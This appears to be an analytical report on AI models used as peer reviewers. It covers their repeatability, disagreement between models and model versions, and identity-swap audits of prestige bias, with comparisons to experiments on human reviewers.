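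Much of the difference comes from the number of runs. Suppose a model gives each paper its usual rating 95% of the time and the next rating down 5% of the time. Two runs will differ 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time, but ten runs will all agree only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A developer could truthfully report that the model's ratings vary on fewer than one paper in ten, based on two runs, or on about four in ten, based on ten runs.

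The conversion also depends on whether a model's ratings are equally unstable across all papers. A model might instead repeat its rating exactly on most papers and split evenly between two ratings on the rest.

| Papers with different ratings in two runs | Papers with ten identical ratings, if all are equally unstable | Papers with ten identical ratings, if some are coin flips and the rest never change |
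|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 90% |
| 10% | 58% | 80% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 38% | 5% | 24% |

If each paper's score moves between at most two values, GPT-6 Sol's 56.5% means that two runs would differ on between 10% and 22% of papers. That is less consistent than the best results of Leysen and colleagues, but their other models and settings changed ratings 10–38% of the time, so the two studies' results are much closer than they look.

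The rating scale also matters, because a coarse one hides small changes. When Guo reran GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 24 papers, both repeated every rating on ICLR's four-point scale, but their estimates of a paper's percentile typically differed by two points between runs. In the Auckland study, all ten scores were within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of papers, so a coarser scale would have hidden many of these changes.

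The task may explain some of the remaining gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5's figure was 6% when Leysen and colleagues asked it only for a rating. The figure was at least 10% when it wrote a review first, perhaps because the rating then depended on the review, which also varied.

Checking how often a new run moves a paper across the acceptance threshold is more useful than checking whether the score changes at all. In Guo's tests, a new run moved one of 22 papers across the threshold with Opus 4.6, one of 24 with Opus 5.5, three of 24 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five of 24 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Voss treats even a shift from 6 to 7 between two readings of the same paper as a failure. This standard seems too strict, since few human reviewers would meet it and a one-point change often makes no difference to the decision.

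A tester can't use one model's repeatability figure for another, because repeatability differs between models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of their models review ten papers ten times each. The scores for a paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how well models predict acceptance, found that GPT-5.4's results were stable over two runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's varied by several points. The researchers then switched to GPT-5.5 for their main results without repeating the check.

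A self-agreement figure from one task doesn't carry over to another either. *Into the Unknown* (2026) has AI agents attempt open research problems and an AI judge grade their submissions against a detailed rubric. Two judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade all four times, but Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 57.7%, although it had been steady in Guo's test. This may be partly because a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion, so a different rating on one criterion can change the grade.

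Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 ICLR submissions three times. The standard deviation of a paper's scores averaged only 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, but the rankings from two runs had a correlation of just 0.363. The model gave most papers similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but may not make the scores much more accurate.

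The Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three such runs a reliability of about 0.63. That average correlated at 0.204 with the human scores. Removing all the remaining noise would raise the correlation to roughly 0.204/√0.63 ≈ 0.26, still well below the 0.445 of a single human reviewer. Averaging also didn't correct the model's tendency to give high scores. On a smaller set of papers, kappa at the fixed passing score of 6 stayed at about 0.05 no matter how many of the five runs Huang and Zhou averaged.

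### Different models on the same papers

Different models disagree far more than repeat runs of one model do. Leysen and colleagues gave six AI reviewers the same 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and the same form. Five were language models, and the sixth, Jev, returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The share of submissions they rated as accepts ranged from 7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 99% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Jev, using Jev's most likely rating for each paper. ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before.

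If one evaluator accepts 7% of papers and another accepts 99%, they must disagree on at least 92% of them, even if they rank the papers in the same order. These models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between pairs of models' ratings ranging from 0.15 to 0.66, though the coarse scale probably lowers these figures by leaving many papers tied.

In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) found a similar spread among four models that reviewed 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Hamroun regards most of these recommendations as false alarms, because the articles had already passed editorial review. Someone who trusts the journals less might disagree, but models that give conflicting recommendations on the same articles can't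 all be right.

A tester can remove the differences in strictness by making every model accept the same share of papers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *APRES*, where they imitated the NeurIPS experiments with models in place of committees and had each model accept its top 25% of papers. Models from the same family agreed more than the human committees had, but some pairs from different families disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected by chance when each model accepts 25%.

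Two models can agree less often than expected by chance because of random variation in a small sample, or because they score papers by opposing criteria, as when one gives theoretical papers higher scores and the other gives them lower scores. In either case, a conference that used one model would accept a very different set of papers from a conference that used the other.

Zhao and colleagues, who built a system that revises papers using AI reviews, take their experiment as evidence that AI evaluation is reliable. Agreement between models from the same family is weak evidence for this, because related models share much of their training and may make the same errors. Two such models are therefore not equivalent to two independent committees. Agreement between unrelated models would be better evidence, but some of those pairs agreed no more than expected by chance.

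### Successive versions of one model

An evaluator can also change when its developer replaces the model. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. Guo gave earlier and later versions the same papers, prompt and review form, and found that the later ones were much stricter.

| Versions | Papers | Earlier accept share | Later accept share | Papers that moved down | Papers that moved up |
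|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183, chosen at random | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 57, from all score levels | 58% | 14% | 25 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60, chosen at random | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

The fall of 52 percentage points on the 183 papers has a 95% interval of 45 to 58. Guo preregistered this test, with a fall of at least 25 points as the criterion. Run-to-run noise cannot explain the fall, since repeating either Opus version moved only one paper across the threshold, and noise would have moved some papers up. The Gemini result is harder to interpret because Leysen and colleagues class Flash as a small model, so the comparison may involve a change of size as well as version.

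The accept share fell unevenly across successive Opus versions. On the original sample of 24 papers, it was 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, while 31% of the human reviews of those papers were favourable. OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29%. The size of the drop also depended on the papers. On 21 ICLR 2026 papers that neither version reported recognising, the gap between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 was only 14 points.

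The order of the papers changed much less than the accept share. The two Opus versions' percentile estimates for the 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version on the original sample had a correlation of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the update changed the ranking somewhat. But a conference that used Opus only to rank papers would have noticed a much smaller change than one that rejected every paper rated below 3.

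The percentiles also help explain why the accept share fell. Opus 4.6 rated a paper 3 or higher if it placed the paper above about the 42nd percentile of submissions, while Opus 5.5 did so only above about the 52nd. Opus 5.5 also placed the papers lower, at a median percentile of 45, compared with 55 for Opus 4.6. With Gemini, the cutoff rose only from about the 60th percentile to the 62nd, but the median placement fell from 75 to 56.5.

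Telling the models what share of papers to accept didn't fix the problem. When Guo stated in the prompt that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked for ratings to match, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6's rose to 92%. A model that sees one paper at a time can't count how many it has accepted, so it can follow such an instruction only by guessing how the paper ranks among the others.

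Matching average scores don't prove that two versions of an evaluator are equivalent. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 276 finance papers. Their averages were almost identical, at 81.92 and 81.93, but GPT-5 scored 57.6% of the papers higher, 40.6% lower and only 1.8% the same. The small share of identical scores exaggerates the change, because each score was an average of four runs on a fine scale, and even one model would rarely repeat such an average exactly. To learn how much the version change matters, a tester needs to compare the correlation between the two versions' scores with the correlation between two runs of one version.

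### Finding the cause by swapping critiques

A later version might be stricter because it finds more faults or because it judges the same faults more harshly. To tell these apart, Guo took the reviews that Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had written of the same papers and removed every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection. Each version then rated both versions' critiques in fresh sessions, without seeing the papers. These are the accept shares for the 57 papers:

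| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the earlier critiques with the later ones lowers the accept share by 25 points when Opus 4.6 is the rater and by 37 points when Opus 5.5 is, an average of 31. Switching the rater from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 raises the accept share by 19 points on the earlier critiques and 7 points on the later ones, an average of 13.

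Together these two effects account for 18 points of the 44-point fall in the accept share of the original reviews. The other 26 points come from a change in how the models went from their own critiques to a verdict. Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of the papers in its original reviews but only 25% when it rated its own critiques, so its verdicts were 33 points more generous than its critiques alone seemed to warrant. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points (14% against 7%).

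On a larger set of 79 papers, the critiques lowered the share of papers accepted by 35 percentage points and the verdict step lowered it by 30, while the more lenient rater raised it by 14. The critiques had the same effect when GPT-6.1 Sol rated them, so the effect did not depend on Claude models rating their own work.

The drop might occur because Opus 5.5 writes in a harsher tone. Guo tested this by having another model rewrite all the critiques in neutral language while keeping each technical point. This reduced the drop from 35 points to 24, so tone seems to explain some of it, but not most. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the listed weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6.

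So most of the extra faults the later version finds seem to be real. Its rejections could still be wrong, because nearly every paper has 27 faults if a reviewer looks hard enough, and the fact-check did not measure how serious they were.

How much each cause contributes depends on the set-up. In a test on 22 papers, Guo also showed the raters the paper, and the critiques still lowered the accept share by 36 points. But Opus 5.5 was now the harsher rater by 14 points, and the verdict step had an effect of only 18 points. For two versions of GPT Sol, the critiques accounted for 4 points of a 25-point fall when the raters could not see the paper and 21 points when they could. A tester can use the method to see whether changes in the critiques matter, but the exact shares are not fixed properties of a model.

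### Why consistency proves little

Hatzel and colleagues included a dummy reviewer that never disagreed with itself because it gave every paper a 2.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were almost as uniform in Guo's test, each rating 23 of the 24 papers a 2. The models' perfect repeatability is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, since a program that gave 23 papers a 2 and one randomly chosen paper a higher rating would repeat about 92% of its ratings from one run to the next.

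Most of the models used very little of the scale. Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. The two GPT models gave a 1 or a 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of papers they did not recognise, all of which had won awards at major conferences.

Guo also tested the GPT models on ICLR 2026 submissions with known decisions. Counting ties as half, an accepted paper received a higher rating than a rejected one 49% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 51% with GPT-6 Astra, about what chance would give. With percentiles instead of ratings, the figures rose to 66% and 72%. The models could therefore tell the papers apart to some extent, but this didn't show in their ratings. Testers should look at the distribution of an evaluator's scores before crediting it for consistency, and ask for a finer measure if most papers get the same score.

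Instructions may cause some of this compression. Guo reminded the models in the prompt that most submissions are not accepted. Without the reminder, the share of submissions accepted rose by 8 to 21 percentage points for the two Opus and two Gemini versions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise suggests that the instructions in AgentReview, a system of AI agents that simulates peer review, are a likely reason it gives few high scores.

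The same problem arises when AI judges grade other AI systems. In *Into the Unknown*, some pass-or-fail decisions matched perfectly across repeated runs, partly because a judge passed nothing. Reporting the pass rate beside the agreement rate would reveal this.

Making an evaluator more consistent may not make it more accurate, even when it uses more of the scale. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compared an elaborate reviewing system with a one-paragraph prompt to the same model. Across repeated runs on the same paper, the system's scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt. Yet on 300 ICLR submissions, the short prompt separated accepted from rejected papers almost as well, and the small difference did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

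Similarly, Guo found that correcting for the drift between versions made them agree more with each other but hardly more with human scores. When each Opus version accepted the top 30% of papers by its own percentiles, the two agreed on an average of 46.5 out of 56 papers, up from 32 with their original ratings. Their kappa was about 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the NeurIPS committees. Guo also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of acceptable and unacceptable papers classified correctly, using the decisions implied by the human scores. It rose by 0.02 for Opus 4.6 and not at all for Opus 5.5. Only 12 of the papers counted as acceptable, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Guo recommends that conferences fix the model version and check any threshold against current human decisions whenever the version changes.

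## Testing for prestige bias in humans and in AI

An evaluator that repeats its scores perfectly may still favour famous authors. Prestige bias means rating the same work higher because of its authors' fame or institution. To detect it, a tester has to change the names on a paper, keep everything else the same and see whether the rating changes. Researchers have run such experiments on human reviewers since the early 1980s, and their results are the natural baseline for an AI evaluator.

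### Four experiments on human reviewers

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 articles that researchers at prestigious American departments had published in leading psychology journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for "serious methodological flaws".

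The main objection is that nobody resubmitted the articles under the original authors' names for comparison. These journals rejected 80% of submissions, and at that rate at least eight of nine articles would be rejected 44% of the time. That figure is too high, because the journals had already accepted these articles once. But a second group of reviewers often disagrees with the first. If journal decisions had a kappa of 0.17, the average for individual journal reviewers, about two thirds of accepted articles would be rejected the second time, even under the same names. At least eight of the nine would then be rejected about 14% of the time, so noise alone could explain the result.

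Okike and colleagues' 2016 experiment had a proper comparison group. They wrote a fake study of communication during surgery, put five subtle errors in it and submitted it to an orthopaedics journal (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, 2016). The listed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017). Of 256 reviewers, 119 completed a review, 62 with the names visible and 57 with them hidden. Those who saw the names were significantly more favourable.

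The experiment used only one manuscript and had no version by unknown authors, so it can't show whether being unknown hurts authors. *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (Medical Xpress, 2016) reports that the journal had also told potential reviewers that a study was coming. This may have made some of them more careful.

Tomkins and colleagues tested real submissions to WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Using the blind reviewers' average score as a measure of quality, they tested whether an author's fame or institution also helped predict a favourable score from the reviewers who saw the names. At equal blind scores, the odds of a favourable score were 1.63 times as high for papers with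 a famous author, 1.58 times for a top university and 2.10 times for a top technology company. Odds are the chance of a favourable score divided by the chance of not getting one, so multiplying them by 1.63 raises a 30% chance to 41%. Reviewers who saw the names did not give higher scores overall, which suggests that the well-known authors gained at the expense of the others.

In *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) object that this method can find bias where there is none. The scores of two blind reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38, so their average is a rough measure of quality. If papers from top universities really are better, the blind scores capture only part of the difference, and the analysis attributes the rest to the university's name. In simulations without bias, the test could report bias at least half the time, although its false alarm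 rate should have been 5%.

At the published correlation of 0.38, the average of two blind reviewers has a reliability of about 0.55. If papers from top universities were really better by half a standard deviation, the method would show a false bias equivalent to about 0.3 standard deviations of the blind score. That is more than half of the 0.57 that Tomkins and colleagues found for universities.

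The two groups also differed in which reviewers read which papers. Reviewers who saw the names bid for fewer papers than those who did not (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9) and tended to favour papers from top institutions. Stelmakh and colleagues do not claim that the bias is absent. They recommend comparing the two groups' decisions directly, without first estimating the papers' quality, and changing how the conference assigns reviewers.

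Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided the problem of estimating quality by having all reviewers assess the same paper. Its authors were Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university, so only their personal fame differed. A finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then named Smith, Inoua or neither.

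| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Compared with reviewers who saw the version without a name, those who saw the laureate's name recommended rejection less often, by about 26 percentage points, and those who saw the little-known author's name did so more often, by about 17 points. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks to the figures and tables. They could judge these for themselves, so those higher marks can't be explained by treating a laureate's name as useful evidence about results they cannot check.

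The study is limited because it used only one paper and an extreme contrast between authors. The reviewers also knew that their reviews would be part of a study, though not what it was about. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and the paper no longer did significantly worse under his name than it did anonymously. Ordinary single-blind review may therefore penalise unknown authors less than the table suggests.

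Other studies of human reviewers have found less prestige bias. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank on 1,498 papers. Hiding the names made no significant difference to authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports that result for the review of abstracts. The human baseline therefore ranges from little or no effect of an institution to a very large effect of a Nobel prize.

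### How an identity-swap audit works

This kind of experiment is much easier to run on an AI evaluator, because a fresh session contains no record of the model's earlier review of the paper. The method comes from hiring studies in which researchers send employers the same CV under different names.

1. The tester chooses papers that the model is unlikely to have seen, removes the real authors' names and acknowledgements, and checks whether the model can still identify them.
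2. The tester writes author lines that differ only in prestige. Pairing every name with every institution keeps the effect of a university separate from any effect of a name's apparent gender or ethnicity.
3. One version has no author line but is otherwise identical.
4. The model reviews every version of every paper several times, each time in a fresh session.
5. For each paper, the tester subtracts the average rating under the obscure author line from the average under the prestigious one. The text is the same, so its quality cancels out of this paired difference.
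6. The tester averages the differences over all papers, calculates a confidence interval, and counts how many decisions changed in each direction.

Suppose a paper scores 6.3 with a famous author, 6.1 with no author named, and 5.8 with an unknown author. The gap between the famous and unknown authors is 0.5 points, of which 0.2 is a reward for fame and 0.3 is a penalty for obscurity.

The confidence interval should reflect the number of papers, not the number of reviews, because prestige may affect a model's review of a biology paper but not of a mathematics paper. Running the same ten papers another thousand times will not show how prestige affects the model's review of an eleventh.

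Testing for prestige bias takes many more reviews in humans than in AI. If one reviewer's ratings of a paper have a noise of 1.0 points, a tester needs about 390 reviews under each author line for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points. With a noise of 0.3 points, about 35 would be enough if the gap were the same for every paper.

### What the audits of AI have found

Two of the largest audits tested the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, generated more than 400,000 assessments of ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, using 40 invented author names, two elite universities and two less prestigious ones nearby. As a reviewer, the model recommended rejection in 6.7% of assessments without an author line and 5.0% of those with one. A less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points.

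Each result depends mainly on part of the sample. The penalty for less prestigious universities appeared mainly in the biological sciences, which contributed only three of the ten papers. At most 500 of the outputs came from the version without names, so chance could have moved the 6.7% by about one percentage point.

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, collected 27,090 evaluations of only 30 economics papers, each under about 300 combinations of name and institution. On a ten-point scale for getting past the editor of a top journal, a Harvard affiliation added 0.21 points compared with no affiliation, and a top-ranked economist's name added 0.38 compared with a lower-ranked one. Papers published in top journals scored only about 0.16 points higher than papers from middling journals, so a famous name affected scores more than that difference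 in quality did.

The researchers also added to the prompt a sentence about papers by famous authors receiving more "attention and scrutiny". They meant it as a warning against favouritism, but the advantage remained. A model could take the sentence as a hint that such papers deserve attention, so this result does not show that a clear instruction would fail.

In both audits, papers did worst when no author was named. Howell and colleagues found that adding names lowered rejections by 1.7 points on average, while prestige changed them by only 0.5, which implies that even names from the less prestigious universities helped. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that anonymous papers scored 0.73 points below those of lower-ranked economists, though they had only 30 anonymous versions. A missing author line may look strange to a model or suggest an unfinished draft, so the gap between prestigious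 and obscure authors is the safer measure of prestige bias. The version without names mainly shows the effect of hiding them.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, used far more papers. They gave nine models 252 submissions to ICLR 2025 under eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, then compared the ratings of the same paper under each pair. These are the results for five of the models on papers that ICLR had rejected:

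| Model | Highly ranked university got the higher rating | Lower-ranked university got the higher rating | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0% | 10.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

The difference between the first two columns indicates bias, since changing a name can also move a rating for no systematic reason. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. One model's reasoning included the sentence, "The authors are from CMU, so that’s a good sign." The researchers also compared authors with 100 publications in leading venues and authors with none. With every model, the published authors got the higher rating in at least 20% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. The results for gender were mixed.

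Whole-number ratings hide small preferences, so the researchers also calculated a "soft" rating, the average of all possible ratings weighted by the probability the model gave to each. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B gave the highly ranked university a higher whole-number rating only 4.3% of the time, but a higher soft rating 68.6% of the time. The 68.6% figure does not measure the size of the preference, because it counts a difference of 0.01 points the same as a difference of two points. The preference would matter to a conference that ranked papers by fine-grained scores, but much less to one that used whole numbers.

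With QwQ 32B, 21.4% of the rejected papers crossed the acceptance threshold when attributed to highly ranked universities, compared with 17.5% when attributed to lower-ranked ones. Among accepted papers, 3.2% fell below the threshold with the highly ranked universities and 7.9% with the lower-ranked ones. Each group had 126 papers, so the differences amount to five rejected papers and six accepted ones.

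*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Five open models each guessed the journal-ranking quartile of 200 papers three times, with the paper attributed to a prestigious institution, a less prestigious one or none. No model showed a statistically significant bias, but the study's design weakens this result. The less prestigious institution, the Walter Reed Army Institute, is itself fairly well known. The statistical test also treated the three guesses about each paper as if they concerned different papers, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Even so, two of the five models came close to significance (*p* = 0.054 and 0.08). Showing that bias is absent would require setting a margin in advance for how large a bias counts as negligible, as in a non-inferiority test.

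Larger models are not necessarily fairer. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts with and without invented CVs or the names of famous researchers. The smaller models were less affected by this information. One possible reason is that larger models have more information about who is famous, though four models are too few to settle the question.

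### Reviewers and newer models at ICLR 2026

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied human reviews and model ratings from the same conference, ICLR. The human part is observational. ICLR hides authors' names, but reviewers can look up papers posted online before reviewing started. The researchers treated those papers as "open" and papers that appeared online only after the decisions, or not at all, as "blind".

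Human ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, as they would if better-known authors wrote better papers. They rose more steeply in the open group. From the least to the most prestigious institutions, they rose by an extra 0.06 to 0.19 points on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, depending on which of a paper's authors the researchers counted. This difference was statistically significant for the average author and for the most prestigious one, but not for the first author.

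Zhao and colleagues call this an upper bound on the effect of reputation, because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions and may differ in other ways. But the figure may be too low for reviewers who know the authors' names. If only a third of the reviewers of open papers had looked up the names, an average effect of 0.19 would mean an effect of about 0.57 for each reviewer who had. AI also wrote some of the reviews.

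The AI models were tested with an identity-swap audit of 600 of these submissions. Each model read the abstract and introduction, either with no author or with an author described as anything from a "less established researcher" to a senior figure with more than 100,000 citations. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher with the senior author (0.5 for Opus 5). GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this pattern.

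The average size of the effect is less certain. Across all five models, the gap between the most and least established authors was 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another that seems to use the same settings. The descriptions are also much blunter than a real author line, which gives only a name and a university and leaves the reviewer to infer the rest. The study is still the best evidence that prestige bias persists in recent models, because it holds each paper fixed and covers hundreds of papers.

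### Comparing people and models

It would be premature to conclude from the ICLR results that models are more biased than people, even though the estimates are 0.2 to 0.6 points for models and at most 0.19 for people. The models were told about the author's standing, while many of the human reviewers never learned it. The human figure also concerns institutions, whereas the model figure concerns individual careers.

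The models also scored papers within a narrower range than human reviewers did. Papers that human reviewers rated 2.7 on average got between 4.3 and 5.6 from the models, and papers that they rated 6.4 got between 5.7 and 6.5. The human averages therefore covered 3.7 points and the models' at most 2.2, so a bias of 0.5 points moves a paper further up a model's ranking than up a human reviewer's.

Odds are a better common scale for studies with a yes-or-no outcome. The ratios below show how much prestige raised the odds of a favourable recommendation. For the finance paper and GPT-4o-mini, "favourable" means anything other than rejection.

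| Who judged | Prestige contrast | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Finance researchers | Nobel laureate or unknown author | 6.5 |
| Finance researchers | Nobel laureate or no name | 3.2 |
| WSDM reviewers | Famous author or not | 1.6 |
| WSDM reviewers | Top university or not | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Elite or less prestigious university | 1.1 |

The two rows on universities are the fairest comparison, and in them the model seems less biased than the reviewers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* cites an earlier comparison by von Wedel and colleagues that found the same pattern. Acceptance rates differed between affiliations by 1.7% with GPT-3.5 and by 12.5% in previous reports on human reviewers.

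But the WSDM figure may include real differences in quality, while the model judged identical texts. The model also rejected hardly any of the papers it read, all of which *PNAS* had already published, so prestige had little room to affect its decisions. The win percentages from Macharla Vasu and colleagues can't be placed on this scale because they measure how often a preference appears, not how strong it is. To settle whether an AI evaluator is more biased than people, a tester would have to give both the same papers under the same author lines.

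### How lower noise amplifies a bias

A model with the same prestige bias as human reviewers can still treat authors less equally. Suppose two equally good papers sit at the acceptance threshold, but one has a famous author, which gives it a 0.2-point advantage. Its expected score is then 0.1 points above the threshold, and the other paper's is 0.1 points below.

If ratings have a noise of 1.0, the famous author's paper has a 54% chance of acceptance and the other has 46%, a gap of 8 percentage points. A small prejudice rarely decides the outcome when human judgment is this noisy. If the noise is 0.3, the same prejudice produces chances of 63% and 37%, a gap of 26 points, because there is less randomness to outweigh it.

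The effect is much smaller across all submissions. The last row of this table assumes that paper quality has a standard deviation of 1.0 and that the conference accepts 25% of papers.

| Paper's quality | Gap in acceptance chances with noise of 1.0 | Gap with noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 8.0 points | 26.1 points |
| 0.5 above the threshold | 7.0 points | 6.8 points |
| 1.0 above the threshold | 4.8 points | 0.1 points |
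| Average over all papers | 4.5 points | 6.1 points |

Lower noise protects good papers by unknown authors, because a steady evaluator almost never rejects a paper that is a full point above the threshold. Most of the harm moves to borderline papers, so the average gap rises by only about a third, even though the gap at the threshold more than triples. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR, where reputation mattered most for borderline papers and hardly at all for clear rejections and acceptances.

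Averaging human reviews also produces this kind of amplification. Averaging the scores of four independent reviewers halves their noise to 0.5, which gives a gap of 16 points at the threshold, and a panel of eleven would match the steady model's gap of 26 points. To test whether a model amplifies bias, a tester should compare it with the panel it would replace, not with one reviewer.

In this example, noise means everything other than quality and prestige that affects a rating. A model that gives a paper the same score in every run may still have odd tastes that make it rate two equally good papers differently, and these count as noise when comparing different papers. Low variation between runs is therefore not enough to put a model in the right-hand column. Tastes and prejudices also persist, unlike chance variation. An unlucky author can submit to another conference and get different reviewers,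 but if both conferences use the same model, the same prejudice will affect the paper again.

The average gap in points does not show how many decisions change with the author's name. The tester should report that number too, at the threshold the conference would use.

### Why agreement rewards bias

A biased model agrees more with human reviewers if they share its bias. Suppose half of all papers have famous authors, fame is unrelated to quality, and reviewers as a group rate the famous authors' papers 0.5 points too high. Quality again has a standard deviation of 1.0. Three models judge quality perfectly and differ only in how much they favour famous authors.

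| Model's advantage for famous authors | Correlation with the reviewers' consensus | Correlation with actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.970 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 points, the same as the reviewers | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 1.0 points, twice the reviewers' | 0.976 | 0.894 |

The fair model agrees least with the reviewers, slightly less than even the model with twice their bias, so choosing a model by agreement would favour a biased one. The differences are so small that they give almost no sign of this problem, and noise in the human ratings would shrink them further. With a noise ceiling of about one half, as at ICLR 2027, all three correlations would lie between 0.49 and 0.51, and a test on 100 papers could not tell the models apart.

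Shared bias can also make the human baseline look better than it is. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a comparison of single-blind and double-blind review in which reviewers disagreed more when they could not see authors' names. Part of the agreement in single-blind review may come from reviewers reacting to the same famous names, as Tomkins and colleagues also suggest. If so, a tester who uses the more consistent reviews as the reference would be choosing the more biased ones.

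Reviews written without seeing authors' names are therefore a better reference, even if they are noisier. Prestige bias can still affect them, because preprints can reveal who wrote a paper. At ICLR 2026, at least 38% of the papers that received a decision had been posted by their authors before reviewing began.

### Why hiding the names may not blind a model

The simplest remedy for a model that favours famous authors is to hide their names, but this works only if the model can't identify them anyway. Guo gave several models only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 papers whose decisions were public. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and named a first author for 27, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named all 24 first authors correctly. Neither claimed to recognise any of 20 invented titles, so they were not just guessing.

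Other models recognised far fewer papers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60 titles, and two Gemini 4 models recognised one and three. Recognition was also much rarer for new papers. Of 30 ICLR 2027 submissions still under review, Opus 5.5 recognised two and Fable 5.2 one. Hiding the names should therefore work better for a first submission than for a paper that has been public for a year. Papers resubmitted after a rejection are particularly likely to be recognised, since ICLR also publishes rejected and withdrawn papers, and Opus 5.5 recognised 10 of the 30 tested.

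Reviewers also usually see more than a title, and a paper's full text contains citations, datasets and a writing style that may reveal who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study from long before today's models in which software identified 40–50% of anonymous papers' authors, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier publications. The most prolific authors, who are often the best known, are thus the hardest to anonymize. A model with web access could also search for the preprint.

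A model can recognise a paper without favouring it. When Guo had models review full ICLR 2026 papers, Opus 4.6 reported recognising 11 and accepted all of them, including three that ICLR had rejected and one that its authors had withdrawn. At its usual acceptance rates, it would have accepted about five. Opus 5.5 reported recognising 14 and accepted five, exactly as many as expected.

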